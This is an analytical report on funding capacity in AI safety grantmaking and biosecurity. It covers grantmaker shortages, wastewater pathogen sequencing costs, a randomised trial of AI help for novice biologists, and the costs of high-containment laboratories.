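Large compute grants might also help with a shortage of people to assess grants. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving wrote in May that the organization expected to move about $1 billion in AI grants that year. He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions more over the next several years, but only a tiny number of advisers could judge where it should go. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would, by his account, probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

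Many who replied were unconvinced. The blogger Scott Alexander named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund moves millions of dollars with temporary assessors, sometimes including him, who work for a month or two. Muehlhauser answered that some groups want money from other funders, some are waiting for a review, and some could do good with more money but not enough to clear Coefficient Giving's bar. In that last case, the limit is how much more money the group can use well, not the grantmakers' time.

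Marcus Abramovitch estimated that there was one grantmaker for every 28 people working in AI safety, which he thought was plenty. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the estimate left out many people in the field, and that much of a grantmaker's work is finding founders and helping them start organisations. Muehlhauser says this work takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. Aaron Scher wanted evidence that this approach works. He argued that if there is plenty of money and few strong applicants, grantmakers might do more good by doing research or policy work themselves.

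The best evidence for Muehlhauser's view comes from Julian Hazell, another Coefficient Giving grantmaker, quoted in the blog The Counterfactual. His team tripled its staff in a year and roughly tripled the grants it made, and he thinks the impact per dollar stayed about the same. If so, the field could still absorb more money, and a shortage of grantmakers' time was holding back good grants. But Hazell is judging his own team's work, and the effects of most of those grants will take years to appear.

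The same blog argues that AI safety research cannot absorb billions of dollars, because only a few thousand people work in the field, and proposes spending most of the money on media and politics. Coefficient Giving rejected many of the more than 1,500 applications it received for the grantmaking and generalist roles that Muehlhauser advertised. He said it sometimes hires fewer people than planned because too few applicants meet its standard and managers have little time to train new hires.

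### Vetting time per dollar

Compute-heavy grants could save vetting time because a funder can judge a team once and then give it a much larger sum. Jay K, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, noted that a funder's legal risks and running costs rise with the number of grants it makes, almost regardless of their size. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) collects figures, many of them estimates, that allow a rough check. The money and grant figures in this table are for 2025, and the staff numbers are more recent.

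| Funder | Money given | Grants | Staff | Average grant | Money per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | 70 | $1.8 million | $5.7 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 89 | 8 | $390,000 | $4.4 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | 2 | $370,000 | $5 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | 1 | $26,000 | $6 million |

The funders grant nearly the same amount per employee, although Coefficient Giving's average grant is about 70 times the size of Manifund's. Large funders seem to have used the time saved by making larger grants for planning and closer checks. The table does not include the time of Manifund's outside regrantors, who choose many of its grants.

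This seems to be changing at Coefficient Giving. If it gave $1 billion in 2026 with the same 70 staff, that would be about $14 million per employee. It says it has shortened its investigations, and that a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Larger grants have probably helped too, since it has made most of its grants of over $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks this year. It still calls staff time the main limit on its impact.

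Hobbhahn's stages could move more money per decision than that. Suppose a funder makes ten $5 million grants, three of the groups go on to receive $14 million, and one of those receives $108 million. The funder has then granted $200 million in 14 decisions, or about $14 million each, which is eight times Coefficient Giving's average grant in 2025. Compute makes up 80% of the total. But the funder needs someone who understands each pipeline well enough to tell real progress from a gamed measure, and if that takes eight times as long as assessing an ordinary grant, the funder saves no time. The ten initial grants also need ten capable teams, or about 80 people if each team has the eight staff assumed above.

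Adding money to a process that has already assessed its applicants takes even less time. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for the first round of the Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, awarding about £34,000 per application received. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its contribution let the round fund more projects that had already passed expert review, without creating a new selection process. This supports the earlier inference that the round had run short of money before it ran out of good proposals.

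### Large grants made in 2026

None of the large 2026 grants that Coefficient Giving has described comes with a published compute share or a condition like Hobbhahn's plot. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI's renewal is $68 million over three years. Coefficient Giving says it encourages the groups it supports to consider larger compute budgets as well as higher salaries, so some of this money will buy chips and queries. Its *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives, is the closest to the open programme Hobbhahn wanted, but it is aimed at people and new institutions rather than pipelines ready to scale.

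The closest case is Coefficient Giving's $160M grant to Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026. Resolution's founders include Geoffrey Irving, the UK AI Security Institute's chief scientist, and other members of the Institute's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project fund. Their move may help explain why the fund closed to applications that summer. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported the grant in July, and Coefficient Giving describes it as its largest ever for AI safety. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the grant was confirmed only six weeks after the founders first spoke with the funder.

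The grant has a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring success and compute needs. The compute budget will cover tokens for AI systems that help with mathematics and research, and chips for small and medium experiments, but not large training runs. Resolution hasn't said how much it will spend on compute. If the base lasted two years and paid for an average of 40 people at $500,000 a year each, including overheads, staff would take $40 million and leave at most 63% for compute. If it lasted three years with an average of 60 people, at most 17% would be left. Offices, security and a small budget for grants to other groups would reduce both figures.

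Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automating research, which it says will take a lot of tokens. If the approach works, it is prepared to raise at least ten times its initial target of $100 million to $150 million. Its founders are not confident that automation will work in time, and Irving is one of the researchers who warned about undetected errors in automated alignment work. For now they are hiring, and aim to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. They say donors are held back from spending more partly by a shortage of experienced researchers to start new organisations, and that Resolution may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people.

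## Wastewater sequencing to detect new pathogens

Genetic sequencing is the biosecurity spending most like compute. A laboratory that already collects sewage can read twice as many genetic fragments by buying more sequencing supplies, with hardly any new staff, and may then notice a new virus earlier. SecureBio, the nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, runs one of the largest programmes of this kind. The programme was called the Nucleic Acid Observatory until the winter of 2025–26 and is now called SecureBio Detection.

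### From sewage to a flagged sequence

Most sewage monitoring relies on PCR, which copies and measures a chosen stretch of genetic code. PCR is cheap and sensitive, but it finds only the pathogens that people chose to look for. Metagenomic sequencing can also find pathogens that nobody was looking for.

A treatment plant collects a little incoming sewage at intervals over a day and mixes it into one sample. Laboratory staff concentrate the viruses, extract the genetic material, copy any RNA into DNA so the sequencing machine can read it, and add a tag that identifies the sample. The machine reads a short stretch from each end of every fragment. The two stretches form a read pair, which counts as one read in this section. Software then removes poor-quality reads and compares the rest with the genomes of known organisms.

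SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes two searches of these data. One sends an automated alert if reads match a known pathogen of concern. The other looks for signs of genetic engineering, such as a single read that joins part of a virus to laboratory DNA. When it flags a read, analysts use overlapping reads to reconstruct more of the surrounding genome. They once found an engineered cytomegalovirus this way, but it was harmless and came from vaccine development near a sampling site. Both searches could miss a natural virus unlike anything known, so SecureBio is also developing methods that do not depend on a library of known genomes.

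SecureBio and nine partner groups share samples and data through a network called CASPER, and typically sequence about a billion read pairs from each sample. They need so many because viruses that infect people account for only a few reads per million. *Wastewater Metavirome Diversity* explains that most of the genetic material in sewage comes from bacteria, and most of the viruses infect bacteria instead of people.

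### Relative abundance at 1% incidence

The amount of sequencing needed to detect a virus depends on what share of the reads would come from it. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (*The Lancet Microbe*), Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues summarise this share as RA(1%). For a virus that causes short infections, RA(1%) is the fraction of all reads that match the virus when 1% of the population becomes infected in a week. For a lasting infection such as HIV, it is the fraction when 1% of people currently have it.

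Suppose 0.5% of a city catches a virus in a given week, and 12 of the 200 million reads from its sewage match that virus. The matching fraction is 6 × 10⁻⁸. Because this fraction is roughly proportional to the number of infections, RA(1%), the fraction expected when 1% of the city catches the virus in a week, is about twice that, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁷.

Grimm and colleagues applied this reasoning to 481 samples from four earlier studies and to public health estimates for 11 viruses. Their statistical model estimated a separate conversion factor for each virus in each study and let the factor vary between sampling locations. Even when a study found no reads from a virus, the model could set an upper limit on its RA(1%), since a more abundant virus would probably have appeared.

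The next table covers SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, and a common group of noroviruses (GII), which cause vomiting and diarrhoea. Grimm and colleagues count a virus as detected once 100 of its reads have accumulated. The costs are for one site sampled weekly for a year, with the virus detected by the time it has infected either 1% of the population or 0.01%, which is 100 people in a city of a million. The norovirus figures for RA(1%) are 100 divided by the number of reads needed.

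| Virus and place | RA(1%) | Weekly reads to detect at 1% infected | Yearly cost at 1% | Yearly cost at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norovirus, Southern California | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 870,000 | $52,200 | $141,000 |
| Norovirus, San Francisco Bay Area | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 million | $86,800 | $144,000 |
| Norovirus, Ohio | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 billion | $141,000 | $5.9 million |
| SARS-CoV-2, Southern California | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.7 billion | $271,000 | $7.9 million |
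| SARS-CoV-2, San Francisco Bay Area | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 430 million | $144,000 | $2.0 million |
| SARS-CoV-2, Ohio | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 260 billion | $11.8 million | over $1 billion |

Norovirus is easier to find because it spreads through faeces. But location matters as much as the virus, and estimates for SARS-CoV-2 differ more than 600-fold between the Bay Area and Ohio. Rainwater in the sewers, the time sewage spends in the pipes, and the laboratory's method of concentrating viruses could all contribute. The untargeted data contained no influenza reads because the virus was so rare. Estimates for untreated HIV differed about tenfold between studies and may be too high, because some of the matching reads could come from modified HIV fragments that laboratories use as tools.

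### How cost rises as abundance falls

A short formula reproduces the numbers of reads in the table. In each week of an outbreak, the expected number of matching reads is the weekly number of reads n, times RA(1%), times the weekly incidence divided by 1%. Adding up the weeks replaces weekly incidence with c, the share of people infected so far. If detection takes T matching reads, then

n = (T / RA(1%)) × (1% / c)

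For SARS-CoV-2 in the Bay Area, T is 100 and RA(1%) is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so T ÷ RA(1%) is about 420 million. Detecting the virus when 0.01% of people have caught it therefore takes about 420 million × 100 = 42 billion reads a week. At $900 per billion reads, that costs about $37,500 a week, or $2 million a year. A virus one tenth as abundant would need 420 billion reads a week, at nearly $20 million a year. For abundant viruses, costs rise more slowly because laboratories buy sequencing in fixed blocks. In Grimm and colleagues' model, a site pays about the same for 87 million reads a week as for 1.2 billion.

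By this formula, doubling n halves c, the share of people infected at detection, so a funder who doubles the reads detects the outbreak one doubling time earlier. That is about three days for a virus whose infections double every three days, and two months for one whose infections double every two months. Each further doubling of spending gains the same amount of time but costs twice as much as the last. At the usual billion reads per sample, the Bay Area system would detect a SARS-CoV-2-like virus when about 0.4% of people had caught it, or roughly 4,200 people in a city of a million.

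Other spending can gain the same amount of time. In two of the studies, researchers also used hybridisation capture, in which short probes pull chosen viruses out of the sample before sequencing. The probes covered about 40 respiratory viruses. Grimm and colleagues estimated that capture reduced the yearly cost of detecting SARS-CoV-2 at 0.01% from $2 million to $69,100 in the Bay Area, and from $7.9 million to $287,000 in Southern California. But capture is much less suitable for new viruses, because the probes match known ones.

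Better samples and faster processing also help. In preliminary results from SecureBio's work with the US government and the company Ginkgo, sewage from aeroplanes contained a much larger share of human viruses than city sewage. The network's fastest result so far came in March 2026, when it notified a health department of measles seven days after the treatment plant took the sample. SecureBio (2026) expects to reduce this to five days, and to three with heavy investment. If a virus doubles every three and a half days, saving four days helps slightly more than doubling the number of reads.

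### What SecureBio's money buys

In 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave the programme $3 million for one year of additional sequencing. SecureBio aimed for three runs a week on the largest flow cell for Illumina's NovaSeq X machine. A flow cell is the disposable glass slide where the sequencing chemistry takes place. SecureBio put the price at under $1,000 per billion read pairs, an eighth of its estimate two years earlier.

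Three runs a week would total 156 in a year and, at about 25 billion read pairs each, produce 3.9 trillion read pairs. If the $3 million grant covered all of them, SecureBio would have paid about $770 per billion read pairs. The flow cells had a list price of about $16,000 each, or $2.5 million for the year, which is 83% of the grant. That would leave $500,000 for preparing samples, operating the machines and everything else.

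A SecureBio staff member roughly estimates that the flow cell is perhaps half the full cost of a run. By that estimate, 156 runs would cost $5 million, and the grant would pay for only 94 of them. SecureBio may have received discounts, paid some costs from other grants, or taken months to reach three runs a week. In March 2026 the network's public archive held 1.3 trillion reads, including some from 2023. This is a third of the 3.9 trillion, though the network does not publish all its data at once.

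The number of samples may also have held the programme back. Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025) reports 31 sampling sites in 19 cities in November 2025. Lungfish (2026), a project of the network's partner laboratories, reports weekly sampling at 30 sites in 11 states. Sequencing 30 samples a week at a billion reads each takes 30 billion reads, but three runs would supply 75 billion. Extra runs are useful if the laboratories sequence each sample more deeply or recruit more sites. Getting the lowest price also requires filling a large flow cell with about 25 samples, so a small programme must wait for enough samples or pay more per read.

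SecureBio's staff has grown alongside its sequencing. In March 2026 it announced five new employees and a move to 7,500 square feet of laboratory space. At the $250,000 a year per person assumed earlier, the five new employees cost $1.25 million, over 40% of the sequencing grant. The update gives no total budget, but 12 people at that rate would cost as much as the whole grant. The organisation's capital share is therefore probably much lower than the sequencing grant's.

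Nasal swabs require more labour. By November 2025, SecureBio's Boston swab programme was using four field samplers to collect 400 to 800 swabs a week. If each sampler costs $80,000 a year, a swab costs $8 to $15 before any laboratory work. A swab from an infected person contains far more of the virus than sewage does, so detection usually depends more on swabbing someone who is infected than on the number of reads. If one person in 1,000 is infected, 800 swabs have a 55% chance of including at least one infected person. Doubling the number of swabs would raise that chance to 80%.

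### Hospitals, airports and a national system

The most expensive national proposal would sequence samples from patients. In *Threat Net*, Sharma, Pannu and colleagues (2023) proposed testing people with symptoms in the emergency departments of hospitals that serve 30% of the US population. They simulated the spread of a respiratory virus with a model that divides people into susceptible, exposed, infected and removed groups. In the simulation, the network had a 95% chance of detecting a virus like SARS-CoV-2 after ten infected people had come to emergency departments, when 79 people nationwide had caught it. The researchers estimated that the network would cost $400 million to $800 million a year.

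Their cost per test is roughly $1,500. If spent entirely on tests, the budget would pay for about 270,000 to 530,000 a year. The price per test accounts for much of the cost difference between this plan and cheaper ones, and it could fall. Convergent Research's *Towards ubiquitous metagenomic sequencing* (2025) sets a target of under $10 per test and results in under an hour, though no existing machine meets both. One to ten million reads might be enough for a respiratory sample from a patient, which is at most a hundredth of the number used for a typical sewage sample.

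Simon Grimm of SecureBio, who led the *Lancet Microbe* study, proposed a smaller system in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*. He suggests that the US spend up to $100 million a year, of which $80 million would go to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

| Source of samples | Yearly cost | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Nasal swabs from travellers at 20 airports | $44 million | Detection before 0.015% of air travellers are infected |
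| Aeroplane sewage at six airports | $10 million | Detection before 0.04% of travellers are infected |
| Patients' respiratory samples that tested negative for known pathogens | $26 million | Rapid detection of diseases with a fast onset |

The swabs cost 4.4 times as much as the aeroplane sewage and would detect a virus about 1.4 doublings earlier. The swabs might still be worth the extra cost because the two kinds of sample suit different pathogens. Grimm bases these numbers on government cost estimates and simulations that the essay does not set out, so the figures are hard to check.

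*Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing*, an earlier brief by Grimm, proposes a cheaper way to start. The CDC already collects sewage across the country and swabs from international travellers, and companies do part of this work for $37 million a year. Under the proposal, 10 to 20% of those samples would be sequenced, so the government would pay for extra reads but wouldn't have to build a new collection system.

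### The Biothreat Radar

The US government announced a Biothreat Radar Detection System in its 2026 budget request, and Grimm wants metagenomic sequencing as its centrepiece. In its request for the 2027 financial year, the CDC says the system will include metagenomic surveillance at ports of entry. The House Appropriations Committee, which drafts spending bills, supported the president's request to "fully fund" the system. The committee passed the bill 34 to 28 along party lines, according to R&D World, and sent it to the full House on 11 June 2026 as *H.R. 9260*.

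The programme's money was not secure at that point. COSSA, an association that represents social science organisations, reports in its *FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) that the Senate had postponed work on its own spending bills indefinitely. The president had also asked Congress to cut the CDC by nearly half, but the House committee rejected the cut. With a cut that large, the CDC would have had fewer people to act on a new detection system's results.

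The Department of Homeland Security's science directorate also promised "large investments" in biosurveillance in September 2026, along with new staff and possible test sites in Austin, Miami and Seattle, according to FedScoop's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026). In November it named eight finalists in a competition for software that can find known and unknown threats in metagenomic data, as Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (2026) reports. The prizes total nearly $1 million, about a third of SecureBio's sequencing grant.

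### Judging a signal and acting on it

A funder can buy more reads, sites and swabs within months, but it is harder to add people who can interpret the results. As SecureBio processed more data, the small fraction of reads that its software flagged risked overwhelming its reviewers. Reviewing takes expert judgement, and the same experts are also trying to improve the detection methods.

SecureBio now gives the flagged reads to AI models, along with a search tool for comparing sequences and a set of written criteria. The models settle the clear-cut cases and leave the difficult ones to the reviewers, which has reduced the reviewers' work by about 80%. If flags rise in proportion to reads, the same reviewers can handle five times as much data. Sequencing every site at the 42 billion reads a week in the SARS-CoV-2 example would produce 42 times the usual data, so the reviewers would still have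 about eight times their original workload.

Even a correct match may need explaining. In November 2025 the network found mumps downstream of an international airport, but the sequence differed from circulating strains and from the vaccine strain used in the US. It exactly matched a vaccine strain used abroad, so the likely source was a recently vaccinated traveller. A less careful team might have reported an unusual outbreak. *High-throughput sequencing reveals the virome characteristics of wastewater in Gansu Province, China* recommends repeating the sampling and confirming any unexpected signal with a different method.

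The network's measles detections are encouraging but hard to interpret. By March 2026 it had detected measles 21 times, once when only one case was known among more than a million people. A few reads that match the measles genome can be enough to identify the virus, but analysts would want more evidence for one that nobody had seen before. SecureBio also says it does not yet know how many cases the network missed.

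After a detection, someone must decide to act. A sewage sample does not identify a patient, so health officials have to work out who is infected and how ill they are. Laboratories can design a PCR test from the sequence and use it widely, but they must check that it works before doctors rely on it. SecureBio has hired someone to lead its response work, though only governments can order quarantines, buy large numbers of tests or close an airport.

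### Whether early detection is overrated

Some people who work on biosecurity think early detection gets too much attention. One critic argued that detection is worth little unless officials trust the signal and have a plan ready. The critic also argued that most money for preventing catastrophic pandemics would do more good elsewhere, unless the pathogen spreads unnoticed. Testing enough people would also be far too expensive, in the critic's view. At Threat Net's $1,500 per test, testing 1% of the UK population every day would cost about $372 billion a year.

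A SecureBio staff member, speaking personally, agreed that judging signals and preparing responses were essential and needed more work, but thought the cost estimate was much too high because a laboratory can pool swabs from hundreds of thousands of people. One large sequencing run a day would cost $10 million to $20 million a year. Collecting the swabs would cost more, about $250 million a year even at $1 each. The critic had also called disease surveillance well funded, but the staff member replied that nearly all the money goes to tracking known diseases.

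The two largely agreed about fast-moving pandemics. The staff member does not expect early detection to help much against a virus that quickly makes people ill, because doctors would notice it anyway. The main exception would be an outbreak in a country that does not share information, where monitoring travellers could help. The staff member values SecureBio's detection work almost entirely in proportion to the chance that someone creates a stealth pathogen, or would have if they had not expected to be caught.

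Wastewater sequencing could give a long head start against a virus that spreads well before it makes people ill. Suppose a virus infects one American, the number of infections doubles every two months, and each person falls ill exactly three years after infection. If doctors recognise the new disease when 64 people are ill, they do so after four years, when nearly 17 million people have the virus. Wastewater sequencing that could detect the virus at 0.01% of the population would find it after about 30 months, when 33,000 people had it. The country would gain 18 months to develop tests and treatments, enough time to start a response even if officials took months to agree on one.

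The example assumes that the virus appears in sewage often enough to be detected. A stealth virus that spreads like HIV might not, and the HIV estimates from Grimm and colleagues are among their less certain ones. SecureBio has begun to study whether to monitor donated blood, partly because it expects a comprehensive system to need more than sewage and swabs.

The critic also thought a 5% chance of missing a catastrophic pandemic was too high. The SecureBio staff member answered that a cheap system with a 30% chance of detecting one could still be worth funding. Raising the chance to 90% might be worth the extra cost, but raising it to 99% would probably be far too expensive. This argument is more convincing for a donor than for a government, because politicians may struggle to defend a system that usually fails.

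### Who pays once it works

Sequencing sewage is research while its main purpose is to find out how well the method works. The network's preprint, *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026), analyses 1,206 samples from 27 sites, and those data will help researchers even if sampling stops. Sequencing becomes a public service once a health department depends on each week's results. Detecting new viruses requires new samples, so the service must continue for as long as people want the protection.

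The network already operates partly as a service, sending results to health departments and updating public dashboards. Coefficient Giving still pays for most of SecureBio's work and for sequencing at the University of Missouri, while other partners rely on private donors, universities or a National Science Foundation scheme. Donors are well placed to pay for the first few dozen sites, compare laboratory methods and publish both failures and successes. But paying $80 million a year indefinitely would use money that could start other projects, and donors could not order a public health response.

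Biobot, a company that tests sewage, ran a metagenomic programme with academic laboratories during the 2026 World Cup. *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026) describes the programme from the company's point of view. But Grimm argues that private firms have limited incentives to produce and share such data, so the public has to pay for them, as it does for weather radar. In Britain, the government's health security agency (UKHSA) is developing its sewage monitoring with money from a national security fund.

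American public funding is less certain. Money for the CDC's existing sewage programme was running out in spring 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up*, and public health organisations asked Congress for at least $120 million to keep it going. The programme mostly tests for known pathogens. If it closed, Grimm's cheaper plan, which would sequence some of the programme's samples, would also need money to collect samples.

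## Laboratory trials and high-containment laboratories

A sequencing laboratory can double its output with almost the same staff, but much other biosecurity research is done slowly by hand at a bench. A funder can still expand this work without hiring many more researchers, by paying more volunteers for an experiment or by building or renting laboratories.

### The 153-person trial

AI companies worry that their models could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Models score well on written biology tests, but these don't show whether a beginner with a model could do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this question, run by Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

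The team recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the companies' safety filters for dangerous topics switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. All participants worked alone in a teaching-level laboratory (biosafety level 2) for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group had produced them. Three of the trial's five tasks together represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The team used only low-risk materials.

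Four people with AI help (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). One person's result could have erased the gap, which was far from statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing human cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate drop in the likelihood of success to more than a doubling. They chose this analysis after the trial ended, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance. The companies have released much stronger models since then.

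### What the trial cost

The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), whose researcher Luca Righetti was a senior author of the trial. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, helped pay for this test of its own members' products, alongside the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and an independent statistician assigned participants to the groups.

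The total is about $12,400 per participant. Four staff at the $250,000 a year assumed earlier would cost $1 million. Participants attended an average of 37 sessions, for a total of about 22,600 hours, which would cost roughly $450,000 at an assumed $20 an hour. That leaves $450,000 for the laboratory, equipment, materials and outside services, a capital share of about 24%. As with METR's contractors, a funder can buy more of the participants' time without hiring researchers.

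### Buying statistical power

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With only 76 or 77 people in each group, Hong and colleagues had about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

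n = 8.56 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

Here p is the true success rate without AI and q the rate with it. The constant 8.56 gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the standards that Hong and colleagues used. For the success rates they planned for, 18.8% and 40.4%, the formula gives 72 people per group, close to their figure of about 75.

The next table uses the internet group's 6.6% success rate. The cost estimates use an assumed $1 million in fixed spending plus $6,000 per participant, which reproduces the actual $1.9 million for 153 people.

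| Success rate with AI | Difference | Participants in both groups | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.6% | 15 points | 176 | $2.1 million |
| 16.6% | 10 points | 343 | $3.1 million |
| 11.6% | 5 points | 1,125 | $7.8 million |
| 9.6% | 3 points | 2,825 | $18 million |

More money can buy this statistical power, but the cost rises steeply for smaller differences because the number of participants needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. Whether larger trials are worth the money depends on how much a small difference would matter. METR gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy, and a trial only slightly larger than the first could detect that. But a rise from 6.6% to 9.6% would mean about 45% more successes, which could matter if many people tried.

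The cost estimates also assume that somebody can run the trials. A trial of 1,125 people would be more than seven times the size of the 2025 trial, so it would need several sites or several years. METR thinks the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of talented staff, especially people who are excellent at operations, and that cost matters less.

Better design can greatly reduce the number of participants a trial needs. To detect a 1.4-fold improvement, a trial needs about 3,600 people if 6.6% succeed without help, but only about 200 if half do. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly reports that the team could detect differences more easily in single tasks and steps because more people completed them. But success at one step is weaker evidence of whether somebody could make a virus.

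A larger pilot would also have helped, and a pilot costs little compared with a trial too small to answer its question. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, also well above the actual results. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots or longer trials for future studies.

### Written tests beside bench trials

METR estimates that two written tests, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million to develop, so a written test is not always cheaper to create than a trial. It is far cheaper to repeat, because an evaluator pays only for the queries to a new model, while a new trial needs new participants. But METR notes that models now outperform experts on most such tests within months, after which a high score gives little information about how dangerous a new model is.

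A written test also shows only whether a model knows the right answer, not whether it can teach a beginner to carry it out. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* examines an intermediate step, in which novices work on computer-based biology problems. It reports substantial gains from AI help across eight sets of problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Hong and colleagues found much smaller gains in the laboratory, where participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The two studies differ in other ways, but they suggest that novices gain more from AI on computer-based problems than in the laboratory.

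The trial affected expert opinion. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after forecasters saw the trial's result and one another's estimates. Some of that agreement may have come from seeing the other estimates.

METR would like a trial about every six months, which would cost $3.8 million a year at the 2025 price. If each trial still took four people more than a year, the programme would need at least two teams. Even with several larger trials, novice studies could use only a few tens of millions of dollars a year.

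Some critics think researchers should study experts instead of novices, because experts with AI help could do more harm. This would cost more, since 156 hours of a virologist's time costs $23,400 at an assumed $150 an hour, compared with $3,120 for a novice at $20 an hour. METR also expects studies of experts to be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

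### Two high-containment buildings

A trial with harmless materials can use an ordinary laboratory, but testing a vaccine against live Ebola virus requires a biosafety level 4 laboratory, where staff in the United States typically wear sealed suits with their own air supply.

| | National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories, Boston | National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility, Kansas |
|---|---|---|
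| Construction cost | $178 million planned, about $197 million later | $451 million at first estimate, $1.25 billion later |
| Planned opening | Autumn 2008 | 2018 |
| Work at levels 3 and 4 | Still awaiting approval in 2012 | Level 3 registration due in spring 2027, no date for level 4 |
| Yearly running money | $11.5 million from one federal grant in 2021 | About $200 million once fully running, including the science |

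Boston University's building, known as NEIDL, has seven floors and almost 200,000 square feet. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for most of it, with a grant that covered 75% of the total cost according to Contagion, a news site on infectious diseases. The opening was planned for autumn 2008, according to *Court ruling says Biosafety lab construction may continue* (Jahnke, 2006).

Residents of the surrounding neighbourhood had sued to stop funding for the Boston biolab, and the university and the NIH agreed to a second, much broader environmental review (Miller, *Boston biolab plan will be reassessed*). The Massachusetts Supreme Court also demanded further safety studies after an outside scientific panel found fault with the NIH's evaluations (Katsnelson, 2008, *More delay for Boston biolab*). When the first laboratories opened in 2012, the university was still waiting for approval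 to work at biosafety levels 3 and 4, according to Barlow, a writer for the university.

The Kansas facility, NBAF, has 574,000 square feet and will be the first in the United States able to house cattle at biosafety level 4. It is meant to replace Plum Island, an ageing animal disease centre off the coast of New York. Fortune (2023) reports that the price more than doubled after the National Research Council questioned the choice of site in 2010. Associated Press (2019) reports that the facility was originally due to open in 2018.

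The Department of Homeland Security built NBAF and transferred it to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) in February 2024. Its laboratories for levels 3 and 4 were still not running in July 2026, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Suitability of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility's Design* (2026). The builders had declared the work complete, but a contractor's list of problems included leaking room seals and an unreliable air supply. An outside review had also found that 57 pieces of evidence from the safety checks were missing.

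By April 2026 the USDA had spent $40.5 million on repairs and a new round of checks, and an estimated $35.3 million on running laboratories that could not do their intended work. It had stopped research at Plum Island in 2025, although diagnosis continued there. The country therefore had less laboratory capacity for these diseases than before, despite spending $1.25 billion on a replacement.

### Running costs and trained people

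The US Government Accountability Office's *National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility* (2020) reports a USDA estimate of $200 million a year for the facility's operations and science. At that rate, running costs match the cost of construction in a little over six years. If the building lasts 30 years, construction comes to about $42 million a year, about a fifth of the running cost.

The USDA planned for 421 full-time posts, with 286 in operations and maintenance and 135 in science, or about two support posts for each scientific one. Operations staff must also be in place first. The USDA planned to have 269 of them in 2020, when it expected only 46 people in the science programme. A high-containment building therefore needs a large fixed staff as well as equipment. Adding scientists once the support staff are in place costs comparatively little, but running the building half empty makes each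 experiment very expensive.

If each of the 421 people cost $250,000 a year, staff would account for $105 million, over half of the running cost. In the formula from the start, the construction money counts as S, spending that needs few researchers. But once the building opens, the field needs more trained people, so a funder who pays for construction to get around a shortage of researchers will make that shortage worse a few years later.

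The USDA faced this problem before its Kansas laboratory was working. Some of Plum Island's experts did not want to move to Kansas, so the USDA set up a graduate programme to train replacements, which had 16 students by June 2020. In May 2026, NBAF's director said the facility would soon hire 150 people, bringing its staff to about 400, according to KSAL's *Animal Disease Facility Still Not Fully Operational*.

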